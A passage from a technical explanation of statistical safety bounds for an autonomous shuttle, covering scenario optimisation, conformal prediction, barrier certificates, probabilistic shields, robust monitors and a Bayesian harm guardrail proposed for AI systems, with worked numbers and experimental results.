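The *scenario approach* relates the cost of tuning to the number of quantities the engineer adjusts. The engineer collects *m* sampled situations ω₁ to ωₘ and solves an optimisation problem:

minimise c(x), subject to g(x, ωᵢ) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to m

Here x holds the *d* adjustable quantities, c is something to keep small, such as waiting time, and g(x, ωᵢ) ≤ 0 means that the setting x is safe in situation ωᵢ. Both functions have to be convex in x, which implies that any blend of two safe settings is also safe. The solution is safe in every sampled situation, and the question is how often it will be unsafe in a new one. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, set out the standard answer. The probability that this violation rate exceeds ε is at most

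Σ C(m, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summing from i = 0 to d − 1

The exact binomial bound for a record with *d* − 1 failures uses the same sum. This is because at most *d* of the sampled situations determine the solution. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, so they act much like fresh trials.

To guarantee a violation rate of at most 5 in 100 million with 95% confidence, the shuttle's engineer needs 60 million recorded situations when adjusting one quantity, such as the smallest gap in traffic that the shuttle will enter, and 126 million when adjusting three. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives a simpler formula for a number that is always sufficient, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where ε is the violation rate, β is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the number of quantities adjusted. For three quantities,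 it gives 240 million.

Older formulas required many more samples. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) gives a requirement of more than 200,000 samples for 15 quantities, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 and a β of 1 in 100,000. The simpler formula requires about 53,000 for the same case.

An engineer can solve the problem once, before deployment, and install the resulting settings, or a controller can solve a new problem at every step. In the predictive controllers that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) discusses, each sample is a possible sequence of disturbances over the next stretch of time. The engineer fixes the number of samples and the violation rate beforehand, and the controller computes the action during operation. A vehicle that replans several times a second can't process 60 million samples each time, so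 solving at every step is realistic for violation rates nearer 1 in 1,000.

### Simulated rollouts

If the engineer tests a finished controller on new simulations, the bound needs no allowance for tuning. Vincent and colleagues run the controller many times in a simulator with random conditions and treat each complete run, or *rollout*, as one trial. For success or failure, they use the exact binomial bound. They also bound graded outcomes, such as how close the shuttle came to another vehicle. The engineer sorts the results and uses one of the worst as a limit on a chosen percentile. For example, after 299 rollouts, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new rollout has at most a 1% chance of being worse than the worst one observed. The number of rollouts needed doesn't depend on how complicated the robot is.

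The method assumes that rollouts are independent and that the simulator reproduces reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues relax the second assumption by adding to the bound a limit on how much the true failure probability can exceed the simulated one. For the shuttle, that limit would have to be well below 5 in 100 million, and checking it would take about as much road data as the simulator was supposed to save.

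Engineers normally compute these bounds before deployment. In principle, the shuttle could run rollouts at the kerb, starting from the traffic it sees, which would give a bound for that situation if the simulator were accurate. But 300 rollouts without a collision would only bound the collision probability at 1 in 100, which is 200,000 times what the regulator accepts.

### Split conformal prediction

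*Conformal prediction* can take any predictor, such as a neural network that forecasts where an approaching car will be, and add a margin that covers the true outcome at a chosen rate. In the *split* version, the engineer trains the predictor on one set of data and sets the margin with another, the *calibration set*:

1. The engineer chooses a *score* that measures how wrong a prediction was. For the shuttle, it could be the distance between a car's predicted and actual positions three seconds later.
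2. The engineer computes the scores of the *n* calibration cases and sorts them from smallest to largest.
3. For a miss rate α, the engineer takes the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the margin *q*. If k is greater than n, the margin is infinite.
4. In operation, the shuttle predicts the car's position and draws a circle of radius *q* around it.

With 199 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5%, k is 190, so the radius is the 190th smallest error.

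The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy this. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The car is outside the circle only if that rank is above k, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), at most α. In the example, this is 10/200, or 5%. The argument holds even for a poor predictor, but the circle is larger.

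O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the scenario approach gives the same result. Finding the smallest radius that covers all but *r* of the calibration errors is a scenario problem with one adjustable quantity and *r* discarded samples. The average violation rate is at most (r + 1)/(n + 1), which is again 10/200 for nine discarded samples out of 199.

As with the protection level in satellite navigation, the probability is fixed and the size of the error varies. The engineer sets the predictor, score, miss rate and radius in advance. During operation, the shuttle computes the prediction and checks its path against the circle.

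### How small a miss rate can be

The margin is finite only if k is no greater than n, so the miss rate can't be below 1/(n + 1). With the emergency brake described earlier, the shuttle's controller is allowed to make a dangerous error at 5 crossings in a million. If every miss counts as a dangerous error, a finite circle needs at least 199,999 calibration cases, which a hundred shuttles would collect in ten days. Without the brake, the miss rate would have to be 5 in 100 million, and the same fleet would need nearly three years to collect the required 19,999,999 cases.

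When the calibration set has only the minimum number of cases, the radius is the largest error in the set. If a tracking fault placed just one of those cars 80 metres from its true position, the shuttle would draw an 80-metre circle around every car and rarely cross.

The simple bound required 600,000 clean trials for the same 5 in a million. Conformal prediction needs a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. The 5 in a million is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is higher. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 600,000 calibration cases, the same as for the simple bound.

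### Conformal risk control and planning

Ordinary conformal prediction treats a miss by 10 centimetres like a miss by 10 metres. *Conformal risk control* replaces the miss with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance from the car to the edge of the circle, capped at 10 metres and divided by 10. The loss is zero if the car is inside, and it must never increase when the circle grows. The engineer chooses the smallest radius for which

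(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss in the new case is at most α. For example, with 999 calibration cases and an α of 1%, the total calibration loss can be at most 9. The smallest possible α is still 1/(n + 1), so grading losses by size does not reduce the minimum number of cases needed for a given α.

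A planner can treat the predicted region as a solid obstacle. If the car stays inside its region and the shuttle stays outside, allowing for the size of both vehicles, they can't collide. The probability of a collision with that car is therefore at most α. If no path avoids the region, the shuttle waits. Vincent and colleagues mention earlier work that puts such regions around pedestrians' predicted movements.

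A crossing takes several seconds, so the shuttle needs a region for each moment. If it plans for 30 moments and the engineer divides the miss rate equally among them with the union bound, the minimum number of calibration cases rises from 199,999 to 5,999,999. The engineer can instead compute one score per crossing by dividing the error at each moment by the typical error for that moment and taking the largest result. The 199,999 cases then suffice for the whole crossing, although the regions may be somewhat larger than necessary at some moments.

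### Coverage in each situation

A conformal guarantee is marginal, so the misses may be concentrated in foggy crossings. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that a method can't guarantee coverage in every situation, whatever the distribution of the data, unless its prediction intervals are infinitely long on average. Fog density and vehicle speed vary continuously, so the shuttle never meets exactly the same situation twice, and the data can't rule out that predictions fail badly in some narrow range between the recorded values. To guarantee coverage there too, a method must always allow for an unlimited error. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals that only have to contain the mean or median outcome in each situation.

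If we further assume that similar situations have similar errors, some methods approach the intended coverage in each situation as the amount of data grows without limit. This assumption is reasonable for gradually thickening fog, but less so for a camera that works until the sun reaches a certain angle and then detects nothing.

*Grouped calibration* needs no such assumption. The engineer divides the situations into a few groups, such as fog and clear weather, and computes a separate radius for each. The proof then applies within each group. Akhtar and Tanveer used this method to bring the weaker route in their image classifiers close to its target. In operation, the shuttle identifies which group its situation belongs to and looks up the radius, so it also has to recognise fog reliably. The main drawback is that the shuttle would need 199,999 foggy cases. The fleet would have to make about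 20 million crossings to collect them, which would take three years, as long as it would need to do without the brake.

### Dependent readings and reacting traffic

Sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are not exchangeable with readings from another day, because errors persist from one reading to the next, as they did in the Hong Kong drives. Vincent and colleagues note that the usual solution in robotics is to treat a whole trajectory as one case. The single score per crossing does this, but crossings on the same foggy morning are still dependent, so the calibration data should cover many days.

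The planner can also change the behavior it is trying to predict. Suppose the engineer collected the calibration data while the shuttle waited for gaps of at least six seconds, so drivers had no reason to brake for it. With the resulting small circles, the shuttle starts entering four-second gaps, and some drivers brake while others speed up to get past first. The calibration errors are then no longer representative of the traffic the shuttle meets.

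Collecting new data with the new planner gives a new radius, which changes the planner's behaviour again. An engineer can make these changes in small steps and hope that the radius settles, but the conformal proof does not guarantee that it will. A safer approach is to fix the planner and its radius, then count failures in complete crossings, on the road or in a simulator whose drivers react. The bound then comes from these trials, which include the drivers' reactions, and the radius only has to make the planner work well.

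### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive conformal inference* gives up the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the margin during operation. At step *k* the system uses a miss-rate setting αₖ to choose its margin from past errors. It then sees whether the outcome fell outside the region and updates the setting:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0095, which enlarges the region. Each success raises the setting by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

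The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When the setting falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and the next outcome can't be a miss, so the setting never falls much further. When it rises above 1, the region becomes empty and the next outcome must be a miss. The setting therefore stays within a fixed range, which is possible only if the share of misses approaches α. After *T* steps, the share differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), or about one percentage point after 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. This holds even if the weather changes, successive readings depend on each other, or drivers react to the shuttle.

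The guarantee covers the long-run frequency of misses and does not give a probability for the next crossing. All the misses could still happen in fog. The method also works badly when the target miss rate is very low. With a target of 5 in a million and a step size of 0.01, one miss would make the region infinite for about 200,000 crossings. The shuttle would wait at the kerb for 10,000 hours of service, and the long-run miss rate would meet the target because the shuttle was not crossing. A step size far below the target would avoid this, but the method would then take billions of crossings to adapt.

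The engineer fixes the target and the step size beforehand. The system computes the errors, the setting and the margin as it runs.

### Weighting misses by severity

Ordinary adaptive conformal inference responds equally to a near miss and a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, published in May 2026, make the correction depend on the damage. Their controller predicts a safety margin for each possible action and takes only actions whose predicted margin is at least as large as a threshold based on past prediction errors. A violation can then happen only if the prediction error exceeds the threshold. After such a miss, the update replaces eₖ with

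Lₖ = eₖ(1 + βcₖ)

where cₖ is the cost of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly cost counts. In the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average cost per step is at most α/β. With an α of 10% and a β of 100, the average cost can be at most 0.001.

The proof assumes that the controller always has an acceptable action, even when the threshold has risen to the largest possible prediction error. Wu and colleagues suggest a fallback such as emergency braking or hovering, but a shuttle halfway across the road may have no acceptable action.

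They tested the method on four simulated control problems whose conditions changed over time. In each, they made the task conflict with the safety limits, and each run lasted 10,000 steps. Their most detailed results come from MountainCar, in which a car in a valley is rewarded for speed but has to keep its speed and position within limits:

| Target α | Method | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task score (higher is better) |
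|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Standard | 23.37% | 0.0208 | 2.17 |
| 50% | Cost-aware | 4.85% | 0.0041 | 2.02 |
| 10% | Standard | 5.98% | 0.0038 | 2.06 |
| 10% | Cost-aware | 1.53% | 0.0008 | 1.91 |
| 1% | Standard | 0.89% | 0.0002 | 1.94 |
| 1% | Cost-aware | 0.30% | 0.0001 | 1.88 |

At each target, the cost-aware version has far fewer violations and a slightly lower task score. But comparing the two methods at equal targets favors the cost-aware version, because it counts costs as well as misses, which makes its effective target miss rate lower. With a 1% target, the standard method has fewer violations, lower cost and a higher task score than the cost-aware method with a 10% target. On this problem, an engineer could have done at least as well by lowering the standard method's target. The table also shows results from only one random seed.

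Recovery speed is the better evidence for weighting by severity. In an example from another of the four problems, both methods left the safe region when conditions changed. The cost-aware version returned after one violation, while the standard one had ten over the same period. Both methods adjust only after violations occur, so they are better suited to frequent minor harms, such as uncomfortably hard braking, than to collisions.

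## Bounds from a model of how the system moves

A model of how the shuttle and the traffic around it move lets an engineer bound the risk in one particular state, for example when a car is 60 metres away and approaching at 50 kilometres per hour. A count of trials gives only an average over crossings. A model gives a conditional guarantee, as long as the model is correct. It usually has the form

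xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step *k* (such as positions and speeds), uₖ is the action, and wₖ is a random disturbance (such as another driver's braking). The engineer specifies how likely each disturbance is.

In principle, an engineer can calculate the risk exactly by working backwards, using dynamic programming. At the last step, the risk is 1 if the system is in a collision and 0 otherwise. One step earlier, the risk in each state is the average risk of the states that may follow it, and the same calculation is repeated back to the present. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) point out that this is infeasible when positions and speeds vary continuously, because the calculation would have to cover infinitely many states. Practical methods compute an upper limit on the risk instead.

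### Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. A gambler's money is an example if no game favours the gambler. Suppose a gambler starts with 5p, can't borrow, and stops on reaching £1. On average, the gambler ends with at most 5p. The chance of reaching £1 is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would bring the average above 5p.

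The same argument works for any supermartingale that starts at *m* and is never negative. If it reaches 1 with probability *p*, its average when it stops is at least p × 1 and can't exceed *m*, so *p* is at most *m*. This is *Ville's inequality*, which *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) traces to Ville's 1939 work. The inequality can fail if negative values are allowed, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and almost certainly reach £1.

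The inequality covers all moments together, so an engineer doesn't have to add up the risk at every instant. Adding up these risks makes the union bound very loose for a vehicle moving along a wall.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to every state and turns Ville's inequality into a limit on risk. It has to meet three conditions, which Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, set out as follows:

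- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected next value of B is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *x* is then at most B(x).

For many systems, no useful function meets the third condition. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example of a system that has to stay between −1 and 1 while a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 pushes it at every step. Even the best action leaves a failure probability of at least 30% per step, so the system is certain to fail eventually.

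Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, therefore limit the calculation to *T* steps and let B rise by up to *c* per step on average. The quantity B(xₖ) + c(T − k) is then a supermartingale, because the second term falls by *c* at each step and offsets the permitted rise. It starts at B(x₀) + cT, and it is at least 1 if the system reaches an unsafe state within the *T* steps. By Ville's inequality, the risk is at most B(x₀) + cT. With a start value of 0.0001 and a permitted drift of one in a million per step, the bound over 1,000 steps is

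0.0001 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.0011

Most of this comes from the drift. The system can recompute the bound as it runs. After 600 steps, the bound is the current value of B plus 0.0004 for the remaining 400 steps.

A bound of 0.0011 is 22,000 times the risk the shuttle's regulator accepts per crossing. If a crossing takes 100 steps, the permitted drift must be below 5 in 10 billion per step, even with a start value of zero.

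The engineer does the slow computation before deployment. Jagtap and colleagues modelled the temperatures in a ten-room building, and their computer took 18 minutes to find two suitable polynomials. During operation, the system only has to evaluate a polynomial at its current state. Cao and colleagues also check during operation whether a learned barrier still holds. On a learned robot controller, evaluating the barrier and checking it took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

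A controller can also enforce a limit on drift. Cosner and colleagues simulated a walking robot that passes an obstacle. At each step, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the foothold closest to the planned one without letting the robot's expected distance from the obstacle shrink too fast.

### How loose the bounds are

Laurenti and Lahijanian compared several methods on a problem simple enough that they knew the true risk. A point starts within 0.25 of zero and moves at random for ten steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. It fails if it leaves the range from −1 to 1.

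| Method | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 99.9% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Barrier, neural network | 19.8% |
| Grid with cells 0.1 wide | 24.9% |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | 2.5% |
| True risk | 1.2% |

The best barrier overstates the risk by a factor of about 14, and more complicated polynomials barely help. This is because the permitted drift has to be large enough for the worst state in the safe range, and the bound includes that drift at every step, even if the system is rarely in that state. In the ten-room building, the barrier bound was 1.8%, while the risk estimated from 50,000 simulated runs was between 0.03% and 0.16%.

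The grid method divides the safe range into cells, calculates the lowest and highest probability of moving between each pair of cells, and works backwards using the least favourable values. Its bound approaches the true risk as the cells shrink. During operation, the system only has to look up its cell. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. If each quantity is divided into 100 intervals, a state with six quantities needs a trillion cells.

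A better-chosen barrier can make the risk bound much smaller. Suppose the shuttle has to avoid touching a vehicle 11 metres away for 100 steps, the expected distance never shrinks, and they can never be more than 20 metres apart. A barrier that falls in a straight line from 1 at contact to 0 at 20 metres gives a bound of 45%. Cosner and colleagues instead use *Freedman's inequality*, which takes the size of the disturbances into account. If no step brings the vehicles more than 1 metre closer than expected, and the standard deviation per step is 0.1 metres, the bound is 7 in a billion. Freedman's proof also relies on a non-negative supermartingale, but builds it from an exponential function, so the first bound is high mostly because its barrier is a straight line.

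### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a plan violates a requirement. The shuttle's planner could look for the quickest path on which the probability of touching another car is at most ε. If the error in the predicted gap between them is normally distributed, the planner can replace this with an ordinary constraint that the predicted gap be at least a certain number of standard deviations. If ε is 5 in 100 million, that number is 5.33, the same multiplier as in satellite navigation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the predicted gap must then be at least 2.7 metres, compared with 1.2 metres if ε is 1%.

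The planner solves an optimisation problem every time it replans. The problem grows with the number of steps and obstacles, and it becomes much harder when the planner must also decide on which side to pass each obstacle. If the plan has several chance constraints, the planner must also divide a risk budget among them.

Cleaveland and colleagues object that chance constraints ignore the margin by which a system meets its requirements, so missing a wall by a centimetre counts the same as missing it by a metre. Limiting the risk of each plan also doesn't by itself limit the risk of the whole crossing, because a shuttle that replans several times a second carries out only the beginning of each plan.

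### Probabilistic shields

A *shield* checks each action a controller proposes and blocks those that are too risky. It usually uses a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. Under the usual rule, as described in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield allows an action if the system could then stay safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a chosen probability. If no action qualifies, it allows only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

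Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this rule doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. Their example can be read as a journey with two optional shortcuts and an unavoidable last stretch, each with a 10% risk of failure. If the limit is 20%, the shield allows both shortcuts, because before each one the risk of taking it and then acting as safely as possible is 19%. A controller that takes both fails 27.1% of the time.

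*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by tracking a *violation budget*, the probability of failure still allowed. Taking the first shortcut uses 10 percentage points of the 20% budget. The remaining 10 points have to cover the 90% of cases in which the journey continues, so the budget in those cases is 11.1% (10/90). The second shortcut would need 19%, so the shield blocks it. A controller that skips the first shortcut keeps its 20% and may take the second.

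Heck and colleagues also prove that no ordinary shield can guarantee a risk limit between 0 and 1 and still allow every safe controller. Suppose the system goes left or right at random with equal probability, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A controller that would choose the fatal action on only one side fails half the time, which just meets the limit, while one that would choose it on both sides always fails. When the system goes left, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on the right, so it has to either block some safe controllers or allow an unsafe one.

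Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their shield allows every safe controller. The two results are compatible because their controller must specify in advance how it divides the budget among the possible next states. To take the fatal action on the left, a controller must give the left side 100% and the right side nothing.

Engineers can compute the risks for a simple shield beforehand, so the shield only has to look them up. Heck and colleagues' shields also have to examine the run's history, so each check takes longer as the run goes on. Some of these shields can learn from past runs to allow more actions, but they may need many recorded decisions.

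Most shields also need the true probabilities of dangerous events, which *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges is a strong assumption. *ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that works without a given model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk.

### Inferring the hidden state

The shuttle observes only its sensor readings, not the true state of the road. A *hidden Markov model* describes how the true state changes and how likely each state is to produce each reading. After every reading, a monitor updates the probability of each possible state. It then multiplies each probability by the risk in that state and adds up the results.

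Suppose a car is approaching in 1 of every 100 crossings, the camera misses an approaching car in 1 of every 100 readings, and crossing in front of a car causes a collision 1 time in 10. After one reading that shows an empty road, the probability of a car is about 1 in 10,000 and the risk of crossing is about 1 in 100,000. If the camera's errors are independent, three such readings reduce the risk to about 1 in a billion, well below the shuttle's limit. But if low sun causes the errors, the camera will miss the same car every time, and the risk stays at about 1 in 100,000 no matter how many readings the shuttle takes. The model therefore has to include a blinded camera as one of the hidden states.

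### Errors in the model

All these bounds are calculated for the model, so even a mathematically correct bound can be far too low for the real road. In the example with the vehicle 11 metres away, doubling the standard deviation of the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2 metres raises the bound from 7 in a billion to 1.5 in 10,000, a factor of about 20,000. An engineer who assumed 0.1 metres when the true value was 0.2 could not detect the error from the calculation.

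The model must be extremely accurate. If its probability for some event can be wrong by up to *d* at each step, the risk over *T* steps can be wrong by up to *T* times *d*. For a crossing of 100 steps, an error of 5 in 10 billion per step could add up to the shuttle's entire allowed risk. As with a simulator, checking the model this closely on the road would take about as much data as testing the shuttle directly. A model reduces the need for testing only where the engineer has other reasons to trust it, such as the physical limit on how hard a car can brake.

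Cleaveland and colleagues add an allowance for the difference between a model and the real system, based on how far their trajectories diverge. They note that controllers verified as safe in simulation have performed poorly on a real miniature racing car. The allowance is useful for moderate differences, but the engineer has to justify it with data from the real system or with further assumptions.

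### The worst case over a set of models

A *robust* method replaces each uncertain probability with a range and uses the least favourable values in those ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the ranges from data so that, with a chosen confidence, they contain all the true probabilities. Their shield then keeps the risk within its limit with the same confidence. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates instead of ranges sometimes let the risk exceed the limit.

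The resulting bounds are conservative. If a manoeuvre has never led to a collision in 10,000 trials, the point estimate of its risk is zero. But if the model has 10,000 such probabilities and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, the upper limit for each is about 12 in 10,000, four times the limit for one probability alone. A robust shield would block the manoeuvre even if it were perfectly safe.

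*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to hidden states. The method estimates a range for each probability from simulated runs, and the monitor reports the highest risk, given the readings so far, under any model within those ranges. To reduce the data needed, the method looks for sequences of readings where the highest and lowest risks are far apart and collects more runs there.

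The benchmarks were a game of snakes and ladders with 101 states, a robot avoiding another robot, and an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. Skurka and colleagues compared each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true model. In one version of the robot problem, an ordinary hidden Markov monitor, which uses single estimates, underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did. The interval monitor generally missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor and raised only slightly more false alarms.

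Two monitors that learned from readings without a model did much worse. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction. But the comparison favours the interval monitor, because Skurka and colleagues gave it the list of possible states and transitions in advance. The benchmarks were also Markov models, so a model of the right kind was always available. The results are good evidence for using such knowledge where engineers have it, as in a board game, but they don't show that a model learned for a busy street would work as well.

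The interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate on the larger robot problem, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary hidden Markov monitor and 0.003 for regression. Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for a shuttle waiting at the kerb. The number of states is a bigger obstacle. On a runway problem with 10,760 states, none of the monitors came close to the ideal one, and the experiment with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours.

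The reported risk is an upper limit only if the ranges contain the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge on those probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit, but they give no confidence level for a finite amount. The proof also requires the model to have the right states. When they withheld some of the variables in snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor significantly underestimated the risk for some sequences. Wider ranges can't make up for a missing variable, so the engineer would need a rival model that includes it and a way to decide how to weight each model.

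## Bounding harm when the right model is unknown

An engineer with several rival models of the road could use the highest risk that any of them gives, which is safe if one of the models is correct. But a single model that gives a high risk could then keep the shuttle at the kerb, even after months of evidence against that model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues take the highest risk only among the models that remain plausible given the data. They intend the result as a *guardrail* for powerful AI systems, meaning a check that rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high, but the mathematics applies equally well to a shuttle.

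### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The average of the members' estimates of the probability of harm can be too low if the correct member's estimate is higher than most of the others. The highest estimate is never too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

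Real theories don't all fit the data equally well, so the system has to weight them. A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic model. It gives a probability for every sequence of observations and a probability of harm for every action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × probability that the theory gave to the observations

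The system then scales the posteriors so that they add up to 1.

### Independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate, so after some number of observations N it stays above the posterior of every other theory.

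The system multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. After N observations, this bound is at least as high as the true harm probability, because the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger than the true theory's.

The weakness of this result is that nobody knows N, so the system can't tell whether the bound is valid yet. N can be very large if two theories make similar predictions. Suppose the shuttle's true collision probability is 5 in 100 million per crossing, and a rival theory predicts 10 in 100 million. If collisions are the only evidence, it would typically take about 195 million crossings to favour the true theory by 20 to 1.

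### Dependent data

The second result drops the assumption of independence. Each theory now predicts the whole sequence of observations, so it can account for changing weather, persistent sensor errors, or drivers who become bolder once they are used to the shuttle. It can also account for how the system's own choices affect what it observes next.

The posterior of the true theory may no longer approach 1, but it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. The proof relies on the reciprocal of this posterior being a supermartingale. Suppose two theories each have a posterior of 0.5. Under the true theory, the chance of a near miss at the next crossing is 10%, and under the other it is 40%.

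- After a near miss, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.2, and its inverse rises from 2 to 5.
- After a crossing without one, the posterior rises to 0.6, and its inverse falls to 1.67.

A near miss happens 10% of the time, so the expected inverse of the true theory's posterior is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1.67 = 2, the same as before the observation. Misleading observations can lower that posterior, but they are rare. In general, the probability that the true theory gives to each observation cancels out of the calculation, so the expected inverse never rises.

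By Ville's inequality, the probability is at most δ that the inverse of the true theory's posterior ever grows by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

The system can now form a set of credible theories. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. The set is finite even if the list of theories is infinite. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true harm probability.

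The guarantee covers every moment and every possible action together, so the shuttle can recompute the bound several times a second, or check fifty proposed manoeuvres, without raising the chance of failure above δ. Wan and colleagues' checker has the same advantage.

### Three theories about a camera

Suppose low sun is shining on the shuttle's camera and there are three theories, each with a prior of one-third. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses harm probabilities far higher than would be acceptable for the shuttle.

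| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability if the shuttle crosses |
|---|---|---|
| The camera works normally | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The camera misses some cars | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| The camera is blind | 0.05 | 0.4 |

With an α of 0.03, all three theories are credible and the bound is 0.4. Since α has to be below δ/3, the failure probability δ can be 0.1. With an α of 0.09, the blind-camera theory is excluded because its posterior is only 0.05, and the bound falls to 0.02. But δ then has to be above 0.27, so there may be more than a one in four chance that the bound is wrong at some point.

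The average harm probability, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0257. The second bound is lower than this because it leaves out the blind camera, which contributes 0.02. A guardrail with a carelessly chosen α can therefore be less cautious than one that averages the harm probabilities across theories.

Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't require finding the credible set. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior. For a δ of 0.1, this gives 0.02 ÷ 0.033 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the main bound. The weaker bound can exceed 1, which makes it useless.

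### How much evidence it takes to exclude a theory

The method still needs data. Suppose two theories have equal priors. In the first, crossing is almost perfectly safe, and in the second, the collision probability is just above the accepted 5 in 100 million. For a δ of 5%, the second theory stays in the set until its posterior falls below 0.025. If the only evidence is collision-free crossings, this takes about 73 million of them, more than the 60 million that the simple 3/n bound requires.

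The advantage is that observations other than collisions can also count against a theory. Suppose one theory is that the shuttle's camera misses 1 car in 10,000, and a rival theory is that it misses 1 in 100. If the shuttle also has a reliable radar, it can drop the second theory after about 370 cars that both sensors detect. This can happen within a few days and without any collisions, provided the theories correctly describe how missed cars lead to collisions.

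### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a simulated gambling machine whose arms pay random rewards. It had 10 arms, each described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where its list and a hidden list of the same length both had a one, and each reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory, and all the theories had equal priors.

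The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold set near the typical average of the best arm. This was meant to represent a conflict between profit and safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, but ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected all the arms. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, and each guardrail blocked those whose estimated harm probability was above a chosen limit. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each setting:

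| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Uses the true theory | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | Averages over the theories | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones, and generally less reward than the ideal |
| Independent-data bound | Largest product of posterior and harm | Few deaths and little reward |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Highest harm among many theories | Rejected almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
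| Credible set, middling α | Highest harm among fewer theories | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Highest harm among very few theories | Rarely rejected an arm, so many deaths |

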